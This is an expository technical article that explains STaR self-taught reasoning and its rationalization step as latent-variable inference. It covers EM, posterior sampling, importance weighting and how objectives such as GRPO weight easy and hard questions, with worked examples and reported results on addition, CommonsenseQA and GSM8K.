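# Self-taught reasoning with rationalization as latent-variable inference

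## Rationales as unobserved variables

Self-taught reasoning trains a language model to work through problems using data that contains only questions and final answers. The model writes its own reasoning for each question, a program keeps the attempts that end in the correct answer, and the model trains on those. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added a second source of reasoning, called rationalization. When the model fails a question, it gets the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads there. The reasoning between a question and its answer is missing data in the statistical sense, and statistics has well-developed methods for learning from such data. These methods make it possible to say what the training loop approximates and how far off the approximation is.

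### Language models and their output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer string. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

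Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same input always yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature, then turns them into probabilities. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 brings all four words close to one quarter. At temperature 1, the draws follow the model's own distribution, so the probability of a piece of reasoning is how often it would turn up if the model tried the question many times.

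The input text is called the prompt. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few worked examples before the real question, and the model tends to continue in the same style. This leaves the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, unchanged. Fine-tuning changes them by continuing the model's training on a chosen set of texts, which raises the probability the model assigns to the tokens in those texts.

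### Why the reasoning is usually missing

A rationale, or chain of thought, is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes between the question and the answer. One example question in STaR's prompts is where you put your grapes just before checking out, with five answer choices. Its rationale is that the answer should be a place that holds grocery items before checkout, and that a grocery cart fits best. Models often get more questions right when they write a rationale first. The usual motivation, given in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023), is that a série of correct small steps seems easier to generate than the answer in one go.

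Fine-tuning a model to write good rationales requires examples of them, and most datasets have none. Short answers are often already available, but someone has to write out the steps. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) was an early attempt to supply rationales at scale. It provided 100,000 algebra problems, each with a derivation in words and formulas, because learning the arithmetic from questions and answers alone had proved so hard. Zelikman and colleagues considered such datasets too expensive to build for every interesting problem. Templates can generate rationales automatically, but only for problems with a known general solution or a workable rule of thumb.

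Rationales can now also come from a stronger model. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained on 16,710 maths and code problems, each with a long reasoning trace from one of two larger systems, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. They still list the cost of collecting curated traces among the drawbacks of this kind of training. Copying a stronger model also leaves open the question of how that model learned to reason.

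The typical training item is a pair, a question x and an answer y. The rationale z is what statisticians call a latent variable, a quantity that helps produce the data but is not recorded in it. "Latent" also has a second meaning in this field. In "latent reasoning", the model does not write out its steps. *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026), for instance, replaces the written chain with a much shorter sequence of continuous vectors inside the network, which saves the computation needed to generate all those tokens. A rationale in STaR, by contrast, is ordinary text, and it is latent only because the dataset does not include it.

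### The sum over rationales

Given a question x, the model first writes a rationale z and then an answer y that depends on both. It could reach the same answer by many different rationales, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

The first factor, p(z|x), is the prior, the probability that the model writes the rationale given only the question. The second, p(y|x,z), is the likelihood, the probability of the answer given the question and the rationale. Phan and colleagues simplify the likelihood to a check c(z,y) that equals 1 if the rationale ends in the correct answer and 0 otherwise, reasoning that a good rationale should leave no doubt about its answer. Zhou and colleagues keep the general form, in which a rationale may lead to the correct answer only some of the time, and they allow a set of correct answers because the same answer can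 often be worded in several ways.

The sum, p(y|x), is the marginal likelihood, which here is the model's accuracy on the question when it samples a rationale first. The probability that the model gives the correct answer without a rationale is a different quantity, and Zhou and colleagues use separate symbols for the two.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over rationales once the correct answer is known:

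p(z|x,y) = p(z|x) c(z,y) / p(y|x)

With the 0-or-1 check, this formula sets the probability of every rationale that ends in a wrong answer to 0 and scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1.

A small example shows all four quantities. Suppose the question is how many cakes there are on 2 trays that hold 2 cakes each, and a weak model can write only three rationales. Rationale A multiplies 2 trays by 2 cakes and gets 4. Rationale B adds the number of trays to the number of cakes per tray, which makes no sense, and also gets 4. Rationale C leaves out the second tray and gets 2.

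| Rationale | Reasoning | Answer | Prior | Check c | Prior × check | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sound | correct | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 2/3 |
| B | unsound | correct | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1/3 |
| C | unsound | wrong | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The marginal likelihood is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, and dividing by it gives the posterior in the last column. Conditioning on the answer eliminates C but does not change the ratio between A and B, so A is still twice as probable as B.

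The sum is easy to write out for three rationales, but it can't be computed in full for real text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, and many rationales are longer than that. Sampling can be used instead. Self-consistency draws several rationales for a question and returns the most common answer, which Phan and colleagues interpret as a sampling estimate of the most probable answer under the sum. This helps with answering questions, but training is harder because the gradient that would raise p(y|x) is an average over the posterior, and nobody can sample from the posterior directly.

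### Working with a posterior one cannot sample

Expectation-maximization, or EM, is the standard method for fitting a model when a variable is missing. It alternates between an E-step, which uses the current model to infer the missing variable, here by computing the posterior over rationales, and an M-step, which refits the model as if the inferred values were data. In the cake example, the E-step produces 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B. If the M-step could match these proportions exactly, the new prior would be 2/3, 1/3 and 0, accuracy on the question would rise from 0.15 to 1 in a single round, and further rounds would change nothing. The model would then reach the correct answer by adding trays to cakes one time in three, up from one time in twenty. A real model shares its weights across thousands of questions and cannot fit each one exactly, so reasoning that fails on other questions may become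 less likely on this one too, but the E-step for this question does nothing to make B less likely.

Approximate methods need a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_z q(z) log [q(z)/p(z)]

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. Let p be the posterior and q a distribution that approximates it. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), averages over the rationales q produces. It is infinite if q ever produces a rationale that the posterior rules out, but it can stay small when q omits some good rationales. If q always produces A, its reverse divergence from the example's posterior is log 1.5, about 0.41. The forward divergence, KL(p‖q), averages over the posterior instead, and it is infinite for the same q because q never produces B. If q is the untrained model's prior, the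 reverse divergence is infinite because the prior sometimes produces C, while the forward divergence is log(1/0.15), about 1.90, which is exactly −log p(y|x). With a 0-or-1 check, the forward divergence from posterior to prior is therefore small precisely when the model already answers the question well.

The third tool, importance weighting, deals with the cost of sampling. Drawing from the prior and throwing away failures works, but in the example it takes almost seven draws on average to get one correct rationale, and at an accuracy of one in a thousand it takes a thousand. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) lists this inefficiency on hard questions as the first of two main difficulties with sampling from the prior. The alternative is to draw from a proposal, q(z|x,y), such as the same model with the answer in its prompt, and to correct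 for the difference. Each draw gets the weight

w(z) = p(z|x) c(z,y) / q(z|x,y)

Suppose the hint shifts the model to 0.30 on A, 0.60 on B and 0.10 on C. The weights are then 1/3 for A, 1/12 for B and 0 for C. Multiplying each weight by the rationale's probability gives 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B, the same two-to-one ratio as in the posterior. Without the weights, a training set of hinted rationales that pass the check would contain B twice as often as A. The correction is exact on average, but it can be very noisy. A trace may contain thousands of tokens, each contributing a factor to the ratio, and Zhou and colleagues found the variance so high that they used a biased substitute.

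### Where the idea came from

The word rationalization, in roughly the present sense, comes from Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. They showed crowdworkers multiple-choice commonsense questions with the correct answers and paid them to explain those answers. The first release covered 7,610 training questions and 950 validation questions. The team then fine-tuned a language model to write explanations in two ways. In reasoning, the model saw only the question and the choices, and a second model used its explanation to pick an answer. In rationalization, the model also saw the answer before writing its explanation, so the team did not count these explanations as commonsense reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues adopted the term, but they trained their model on its rationalizations as though it had produced them without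 seeing the answer.

The experiments also suggest how much an explanation can reveal when its writer knows the answer. A standard classifier got 63.8% of the validation questions right on its own and 72.6% with machine-written explanations from the reasoning setting. With human explanations supplied at test time it reached 89.8%, a comparison that Rajani and colleagues call unfair. It still scored 84.5% when given the human explanation without the question. Some of this accuracy must come from real information about the world, but 58% of the explanations contained the correct answer outright, and the classifier very likely made some use of that.

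A year later, *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2020, a different group from the 2025 one) formally treated the explanation as a latent variable. The paper covered sentiment classification and identifying relations between entities in a sentence. Each dataset had only 70 to 203 human explanations, and one had 139 for 68,006 training sentences. Zhou, Hu and colleagues first used these explanations to fit a generator, which wrote an explanation given a sentence and its label, and a predictor, which chose a label given a sentence and explanations. They then ran variational EM, which replaces the exact posterior with a trained approximation. The E-step moved the generator towards the posterior by reducing the reverse divergence, and the M-step trained the predictor on the generator's output.

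Training on answer-aware explanations creates a mismatch, because at test time there is no label to show the generator. They found that explanations generated without a label were often irrelevant or misleading, so they retrieved ten human or machine explanations of similar sentences and used those instead. Their scheme also trained a different part of the model from STaR. Its M-step left the prior over explanations unchanged and improved the likelihood, which is the predictor. When the likelihood is a fixed check on the last line of the rationale, as in STaR, only the prior can improve, so training has to change which rationales the model writes.

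Zelikman and colleagues wrote STaR's model as a sum over rationales but analysed the training as a form of reinforcement learning. Within months, *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed describing a range of prompting and training methods, including STaR, as probabilistic programs whose variables are strings. Its basic case has a question, a thought and an answer, with a small set of examples in which all three are present and a larger set in which the thought is hidden. In these terms, STaR is a stochastic procedure resembling EM. The E-step fills in the hidden thoughts by sampling until one leads to the known answer, and if that fails, it samples with the answer in view. The M-step fine-tunes the model on the results. This was a position paper, and Dohan, Xu and colleagues had tried only rejection sampling, which draws samples and discards those that fail.

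Dohan and colleagues also noticed the trouble with rationale B. They wrote that models sometimes reach "the correct answer for an erroneous reason", and suggested adding one more variable to the program, a verdict of 0 or 1 on whether the thought validly leads from the question to the answer. If the verdicts were reliable, conditioning on a 1 in the cake example would leave only rationale A, but a person or a model would have to supply them.

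## The STaR loop and its original results

STaR starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with correct answers, and about ten worked examples that include rationales. It doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model's reasoning is correct. The whole method depends on Zelikman and colleagues' assumption that rationales ending in correct answers are better than rationales ending in wrong ones.

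### One round, step by step

In each round, the current model generates the data for the next round of training. The first round uses a copy of the pretrained model.

1. The program puts the worked examples in front of each question, and the model writes one rationale and one answer by greedy decoding.
2. The model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. The published pseudocode does this for every question, but only the hinted attempts at failed questions can end up in the training data.
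3. The answer filter keeps the attempts from step 1 that end in the correct answer.
4. The filter keeps a hinted attempt if the model failed the question without the hint and reached the correct answer with it. The program then removes the hint from the stored text, which leaves the plain question, the rationale and the answer.
5. The program fine-tunes the original pretrained model on both sets together, and the result becomes the current model.

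The rounds continue until accuracy levels off.

Step 4 removes the hint because the model will have none at test time.

Restarting from the pretrained model in step 5 guards against overfitting. It also means that each round affects the next only through the text it generates. If the model solves a question in round three but fails it in round four, both with and without the hint, that question drops out of the data.

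### Why the loop stalls without hints

Without the hinted attempts, a question that the model fails contributes nothing to training. Zelikman and colleagues derived this from an objective J, the model's expected number of correct answers over the dataset. With c(z,y) as the answer check, the gradient of J (the direction in which to change the weights) is

∇J = Σ_i E[ c(z_i, y_i) ∇ log p(z_i | x_i) ]

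where the average for each question i runs over the rationales that the model would sample. A correct rationale pushes the weights towards making that rationale more probable. For a wrong one, c is 0 and the term vanishes. STaR approximates this gradient roughly. It replaces the average with a single greedy attempt, which cuts random variation but may bias which rationales the model ever tries, and it takes many training steps on the same batch of data.

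The cake example shows how the loop can keep failing on the same question. Random sampling would sometimes produce a correct answer, but a greedy attempt would leave out a tray in every round. Only training on other questions could change that, because all questions share the same weights. Once that training stops making new questions solvable, the loop retrains on the ones it can already solve and accuracy stops rising. Zelikman and colleagues found that the obvious alternative, sampling more attempts at a higher temperature, gave worse models than the plain loop. It is also slower, since ten attempts take about ten times as long as one.

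The hint lets the model work backwards from the answer, and its form depends on the task. In multiple-choice questions, a label marks the correct option, as in "(b) grocery cart (CORRECT)" in the hinted version of the worked example about grapes. The rationale that follows never mentions the label, which shows the model how to use a hint without referring to it. In addition problems, the correct sum comes before the working, and the model has to write the working and then the sum again. In word problems, the answer appears in parentheses after the question.

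In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues include hinted rationales that the model wrote before any fine-tuning. One question it had failed was how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog. With "bark" marked as correct, the model wrote that the answer must be a way for dogs to communicate, that dogs bark to communicate with each other, and that the answer is therefore bark.

Training on a hinted rationale may also change the model more than training on a successful greedy attempt, which changes the weights relatively little because the model already assigns high probability to that text. Zelikman and colleagues expected hinted rationales to give a stronger signal, at least in the first round, but they could not easily measure the effect because every round restarts from the pretrained model. The hinted model acts as a proposal distribution, and Phan and colleagues interpret the full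 loop as a biased form of EM that gives too little weight to difficult questions when rationalization fails.

### Addition

All the main experiments used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Zelikman and colleagues chose it because its weights and fine-tuning code were public and because it was large enough to write rationales worth training on. Unless a task needed something different, the first round had 40 training steps and each later round had 20% more than the one before, because training slowly at the start produced better final models.

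| Accuracy of GPT-J, 2022 (%) | Addition | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt, answer only | – | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Few-shot prompt with rationales | near 0 beyond one digit | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 76.3 | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | – | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 89.5 | 72.5 | 10.7 |

Each addition problem had two numbers of one to five digits. The team generated 50,000 problems, with the lengths equally common, and drew 10,000 for each round. The rationale was a scratchpad showing the addition digit by digit from right to left. For 624 + 259, the model starts with 4 + 9 = 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1. Then 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 and 6 + 2 = 8, which gives 883. A mistake in the scratchpad nearly always led to a wrong sum, so on this task the answer filter was also a good check on the reasoning.

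With only worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got less than 1% of the two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After one round with hints, it got 32% of the two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds, its accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%. A GPT-J fine-tuned to give the sum directly, on 10,000 examples for 5,000 steps, reached 76.3%. However, STaR could draw on a pool of examples five times as large, and its schedule adds up to about 7,200 training steps over the 16 rounds.

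Rationalization mainly changed the speed and order of learning. Without hints, accuracy rose in stages, and the model generally did poorly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, though not equally well. Part of the early speed came from a longer first round of 300 steps. Zelikman and colleagues couldn't use the longer round without hints, because only very short sums passed the filter at that stage and the model overfitted to one-digit addition.

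In a further run, the team added longer sums to the training data shortly before round 20 and kept the number of examples per round the same. Accuracy on the original lengths quickly improved. The model also solved many sums of nine and ten digits, which it had never seen in training, so some of what it had learned about the procedure carried over to longer numbers. Training became less stable after the change, for reasons the team could not identify.

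### Commonsense questions

CommonsenseQA contains 12,247 five-option questions built from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday concepts. People get about 89% right. Some of the questions are ambiguous. In one, Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the task is to pick where he might have been. The options include both "airport" and "train station", and the official answer is "train station".

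The team trained on 9,741 questions and tested on 1,221 others. STaR with rationalization scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone, even though STaR's final model trained on only 86.7% of the training questions and the answer-only model trained on all of them. GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger that another group had fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0%, which is about six more correct answers than STaR. An ensemble of 39 models with access to ConceptNet itself had already reached 93.4% on the same test questions.

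Rationalization raised the score from 68.8% to 72.5%, a difference of about 45 test questions. That is roughly two standard errors for a test of this size, so the gain is probably real, though the margin is not large. A second ablation (a run with one component removed) helps interpret this result. It tested whether to also include the worked examples before each question in the training text, as Zelikman and colleagues usually did.

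| CommonsenseQA accuracy (%) | No worked examples in training text | Worked examples in training text |
|---|---|---|
| Without rationalization | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| With rationalization | 69.9 | 72.5 |

Without rationalization or worked examples in the training text, STaR scored 60.9%, barely above direct fine-tuning, so training on correct rationales alone did not produce the gain on this task. Rationalization added 9.0 points when the worked examples were absent from the training text and 3.7 points when they were present. The benefits of the two components therefore seem to overlap partly, though it is unclear what they have in common. Worked examples kept the style of the rationales stable during generation. Without them, the rationales drifted from the original examples over successive rounds, and the model got worse at using hints. Zelikman and colleagues left open whether to include the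 examples, because shorter prompts also make the loop faster and might leave the model freer to exceed the quality of the first examples.

The STaR paper also reports a version of the loop without an answer key. The model answered each question several times at a higher temperature, and the filter used its most common answer in place of the correct one. This version did significantly worse than the one with the answer key.

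### Grade-school maths

GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, written in everyday language and requiring two to eight calculation steps. GPT-J scored about 3% with few-shot prompting, with or without rationales, and 5.8% after fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR reached 10.1% without rationalization and 10.7% with it. These scores date from 2022. In *SLM-MUX* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B, an open model not much larger than GPT-J, scored 84.2% on GSM8K without help from the study's other models.

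The improvement over direct fine-tuning is large in relative terms, but rationalization contributed almost nothing to it. Accuracy was 10.1% without rationalization and 10.7% with it, a difference of about eight test problems, which is well within chance variation. The version with hints also took 48 rounds, compared with 36 for the plain loop, so extra training could account for some of the difference.

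The effect was small partly because very few hinted rationales passed the filter. In the published paper, rationalization supplied rationales for 1.2% of the training problems (about 90). In an earlier version, Zelikman and colleagues give 0.5% (about 37), with the same accuracy scores. By the published figures, the model failed about 71% of the training problems without a hint, and a hint led it to the correct answer on fewer than one in fifty of those. On CommonsenseQA, it failed about 22% of the training questions, and a hint corrected about two in five of those.

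A difference between the tasks may explain this. On a commonsense question, the model can reach the marked option just by naming it, and a sentence linking that option to the question is usually easy to write. On a word problem, the model has to produce calculations that arrive at the given number, which it often cannot do if it cannot solve the problem unaided. Zelikman and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the addition results. The hint helped a great deal there, and the scratchpad follows a fixed procedure that the worked examples spell out in full.

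The experiments show that rationalization sped up learning on addition and raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, but they give no good evidence that it helped on GSM8K. A hint produces new training data only when the model can already write passable reasoning that leads to the answer it has been given.

By the end of training on GSM8K, the model solved about 29% of the training problems without hints but only 10.7% of the test problems. In each round, the model attempts problems whose solutions it may have trained on in the previous round, so some of its successes could come from memory. The gap was smaller on CommonsenseQA, at 78.2% against 72.5%.

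In 53 to 57% of cases, solutions that passed the filter had the same number of calculation steps as the human-written solution in the dataset. Where they differed, the model usually took fewer steps, sometimes because it had skipped some and occasionally because it had found a shortcut. In one problem, a van carries 180 bottles, of which 40 contain only cider, 80 only beer and the rest a mixture, and the first house gets half of each kind. The dataset's solution takes seven steps to work through the three kinds separately, while the trained model divided 180 by 2.

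### The ability a model needs at the start

The loop can't start unless some attempts pass the filter by more than luck. Zelikman and colleagues therefore state that few-shot accuracy in the first round must be above chance. With GPT-2, an older and smaller model, the loop did not start even on addition.

Chance accuracy depends on the task. Guessing on a five-way choice gets 20%, and simple cues, such as word similarity between the question and an option, can raise that to about 30%. GPT-J scored 20.9% when it answered directly, no better than guessing, and 36.6% when it wrote a rationale first, which was enough for the loop to work. On GSM8K, where lucky guesses are rare, a starting accuracy of 3.1% was enough. Yes-or-no questions are a bad fit because half of all random answers pass the filter, which adds poor rationales to the training data.

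Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave a mathematical version of the requirement in *RL-STaR*. They treated a rationale as a fixed number of steps, each with the same number of possible results, and assumed that each step depends only on the one before. Their version of the loop omits hints, draws many random attempts instead of one greedy attempt, and fits the surviving attempts exactly.

Their smallest case has two steps with two possible results each, and two wrong steps cancel out to give the correct answer. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability 0.6. Both steps are right in 36% of attempts and both are wrong in 16%, and the filter discards the other 48%. Both steps are right in 69% of the attempts it keeps, so after training the model gets each step right with probability 0.69. The next two rounds raise this to 0.84 and 0.96. The filter checks only the final answer, but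 it improves the steps because correct answers come from correct steps more often than from mistakes that cancel.

If the model guesses at both steps, each is right half the time. Both are right in 25% of attempts and both are wrong in 25%, so each step is still right half the time in the surviving attempts, and training on them changes nothing. If the model guesses at only one step and gets the other right with probability 0.6, both steps are right in 60% of the surviving attempts, and one round of training raises the guessed step's accuracy to 0.6. Chang and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds for any number of steps. Under their assumptions, the loop converges on correct reasoning if the model starts above chance at every step or all but one, but makes no progress if two or more steps start at chance.

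Chang and colleagues tested the result on small models, including GPT-2, with tasks such as converting a decimal number to binary. To control each model's starting ability, they reset its weights and pretrained it on worked solutions with a chosen amount of noise. When the model began somewhat above chance at every step, or at all but one, accuracy rose to nearly perfect. With two steps at chance, accuracy stayed well below that, although the other steps still improved, which the theory had not predicted. They attributed the difference to the trained models putting extra probability on the most frequent steps in the data instead of matching their frequencies exactly. GPT-2's success here is consistent with its earlier failure on addition, because this time pretraining had given it some skill at the task before the loop began.

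## Keeping correct rationales as sampling from the posterior

STaR's answer filter would sample exactly from the posterior with two changes. The model would have to sample its rationales at temperature 1 instead of decoding greedily, and keep trying each question until it reached the correct answer.

### Rejection sampling

Suppose the model draws a rationale z from the prior, and a program keeps it only if it ends in the correct answer. A single attempt produces z and passes the check with probability p(z|x) c(z,y). The chance that an attempt passes at all is the sum of this over every rationale, which is p(y|x). Among the attempts that pass, z therefore appears with probability

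p(z|x) c(z,y) / p(y|x)

The kept rationales follow the exact posterior distribution. In the cake example, 100 attempts produce on average 10 copies of A, 5 of B and 85 of C. Discarding the copies of C leaves A and B in a two-to-one ratio.

The argument is simplest when the rationale determines the answer, but it also holds when the model samples an answer after the rationale. A rationale that leads to the correct answer 70% of the time passes the check with that probability, which is the factor p(y|x,z) in the general form of Bayes' rule.

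The drawback is that each success takes 1/p(y|x) attempts on average. The program would run forever on a question that the model can't solve, so practical versions limit the number of attempts. *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* (Lee, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) defines a sampler that stops at the first correct attempt or after M attempts, and sets M to 1 in its experiments.

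Limiting the number of attempts at each question to M changes which questions have any rationale, but the rationales kept for any one question still follow that question's posterior. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the question gets at least one rationale with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. With M = 16, a question with p = 0.9 almost always gets one, while a question with p = 0.01 gets one only 15% of the time.

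### The gradient of the log-likelihood

Posterior samples are useful because the gradient of log p(y|x) is an average over the posterior. Phan and colleagues derive it in a few steps:

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇p(y|x) / p(y|x)

= Σ_z c(z,y) ∇p(z|x) / p(y|x)

= Σ_z [p(z|x) c(z,y) / p(y|x)] ∇ log p(z|x)

= Σ_z p(z|x,y) ∇ log p(z|x)

The first line applies the rule for differentiating a logarithm. The second expands p(y|x) into a sum over rationales, and the check c stays outside the gradient because it doesn't depend on the model's weights. The third uses the same rule in reverse, as ∇p = p ∇ log p, and its bracketed term is the posterior.

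Fine-tuning on a text z follows this gradient, ∇ log p(z|x). A single small step on a rationale from the rejection sampler therefore moves the weights, on average, in the direction that raises log p(y|x) fastest. In the cake example, two thirds of the average update comes from making A more probable and one third from making B so.

A full round of fine-tuning takes many steps, and EM explains why that can work too. The E-step fixes the posterior under the old weights. The M-step then looks for new weights that maximize

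Q = Σ_z p_old(z|x,y) log p_new(z|x)

added up over all the questions. Replacing the average over the posterior with a few sampled rationales turns this into Monte Carlo EM, and maximizing the log-probability of those samples is ordinary fine-tuning.

Raising Q raises the likelihood by at least as much. For every correct rationale, Bayes' rule gives

log p_new(y|x) = log p_new(z|x) − log p_new(z|x,y)

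Averaging over the old posterior leaves the left side unchanged and turns the first term on the right into Q. The average of the last term is largest when the new posterior equals the old one. Changing the weights can therefore only lower that average, which adds to the likelihood because the term is subtracted. The likelihood therefore rises for large changes to the weights as well as small ones, provided that Q ends up higher than it was under the old weights.

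### Where STaR departs from exact EM

Greedy decoding departs the most from sampling the posterior. It replaces the posterior with a single rationale if that rationale is correct and with nothing if it is wrong. If A were the most probable rationale in the cake example, greedy decoding would never return B.

A more exact E-step is not necessarily better, however. Sampling rationales at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, between greedy decoding (0) and sampling from the prior (1), made STaR's models worse. Zelikman and colleagues report that it produced many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. On addition, the scratchpads degenerated into nonsense and the model stopped improving. Exact posterior sampling would also keep unsound rationales like B. Greedy decoding seems to have worked better in these experiments because the model's most confident rationales were sounder than its average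 rationale with a correct answer.

Using one attempt per question matters less, because a single posterior sample gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of that question's gradient, and much of the noise averages out over thousands of questions.

STaR also takes many training steps on rationales that an earlier model generated. EM allows this, since the M-step is meant to run to completion on a fixed posterior. But STaR restarts from the pretrained model in each round, and EM guarantees that the likelihood won't fall only if the new model fits the rationales at least as well as the model that generated them. In STaR's short early rounds, a fresh copy of the pretrained model may not learn to fit them that well, and the likelihood can then fall.

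The last departure is that STaR drops questions for which the model generates no correct rationale, whereas Q gives every question the same total weight, however rarely the model solves it. By the end of training without hints, STaR was training on 69.7% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 25.0% of the GSM8K questions. Rationalization restores some of the dropped questions, but with rationales from a different distribution.

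### How accuracy weights the questions

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually maximizes expected reward, which is the average of p(y|x) over the questions when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The log-likelihood objective averages log p(y|x) instead. Since

∇p(y|x) = p(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x)

expected reward multiplies each question's log-likelihood gradient by the model's current accuracy on that question. Questions that the model already answers well have the most influence on training.

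Zhou and colleagues found the same weight in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on the correct attempts from a sampled batch. If the model makes 100 attempts at each of two questions, with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.01, the training set will contain about 90 rationales for the easy question and about one for the hard question.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples a group of attempts at a question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), where p is the probability that an attempt is correct. Subtracting the mean reduces noise, and dividing by the standard deviation changes the question's weight from p to p/√(p(1−p)) = √(p/(1−p)).

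| Objective | Weight on ∇ log p | Weight at 0.9 | Weight at 0.01 | Ratio, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | p | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 to 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | p | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 to 1 |
| GRPO | √(p/(1−p)) | 3.0 | 0.10 | about 30 to 1 |
| Log-likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours easy questions, while Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, say it gives extra weight to hard ones. Both are correct because the two papers use different baselines. Tajwar and colleagues state each weight as a multiple of ∇p, so expected reward has a weight of 1 everywhere, GRPO has 1/√(p(1−p)) and log-likelihood has 1/p. By that measure, GRPO favours the hard question by about 3 to 1 and log-likelihood by 90 to 1. GRPO's weight rises again as accuracy approaches 1, so it gives extra weight to very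 easy questions too.

Neither kind of weight alone gives the size of the update, because the gradient also depends on accuracy. In the simplest possible model, each question has its own adjustable score s, and p = 1/(1+e^−s). The gradient of log p with respect to s is then 1 − p, which shrinks as accuracy rises. For expected reward, multiplying this gradient by the weights in the table gives updates of 0.09 for the easy question and 0.0099 for the hard one, a ratio of about 9 to 1. The ratio is about 3 to 1 for GRPO and 1 to 10 for log-likelihood, so under log-likelihood the question that the model usually fails gets the larger update. A language model shares its parameters across questions and won't follow these numbers exactly, but the order of the three objectives is clear.

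In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that rejection sampling approximately maximizes log p, without the accuracy weight. This seems to contradict the table, but the difference comes from how the training program combines the kept rationales. Davis and Recht average over the correct attempts at each question, so a question with 90 correct attempts counts no more than a question with one. The table assumes that all correct attempts are pooled into one training set, where the easy question counts 90 times.

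Averaging only partly removes the accuracy weight when the number of attempts is fixed, because a question with no correct attempts still contributes nothing. With N attempts, the weight on ∇ log p is 1 − (1−p)^N, the probability of at least one success. For the two example questions, the ratio of their weights is 90 to 1 with one attempt, 6.7 to 1 with 16, and 1.6 to 1 with 100. Davis and Recht describe a version that removes the weight completely by sampling each question until it has a set number of correct answers, but this again requires 1/p attempts per success on average.

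### EM with rewards

The link between EM and reinforcement learning long predates language models that write rationales. In 1997, Dayan and Hinton used a correspondence with EM to show that a certain reinforcement learning procedure would raise the average reward even when it made large changes to the parameters. Reward-weighted regression, developed later in robotics, fits a policy to its own past actions, weighting each by the reward it earned. When rewards are 0 or 1, this means keeping the actions that earned 1 and discarding the rest. ReST-EM, by Singh and colleagues, applies the same scheme to language models by sampling attempts, training on the correct ones and repeating. It resembles STaR with random sampling and no hints.

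EM can lead to either objective, depending on what counts as the observed event. If the event is that every question in the dataset was answered correctly, its probability is the product of the accuracies, and the log of that probability is the sum of log p(y|x), with equal weights. If the event is that one attempt at one randomly chosen question succeeded, its probability is the average accuracy, and the posterior is over both the question and the rationale. For example, with two questions whose accuracies are 0.9 and 0.01, the successful attempt came from the easier one with probability 0.9/0.91, or about 99%. Training on a pooled set of correct attempts is EM for this second event, so it weights questions by their accuracy.

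Lee and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two kinds of training. Their method, filtered EM, samples one attempt per question, multiplies its fine-tuning gradient by 1 or 0 according to its answer, and repeats with the updated model. Writing p_old for the model that produced the attempts, the bound for unhinted sampling is

p_new(y|x) ≥ Σ_z p_old(z|x) c(z,y) log p_new(z|x) + C

where C does not depend on the new weights. The sum on the right is the fine-tuning objective on the correct attempts, so raising it raises a guaranteed minimum for accuracy.

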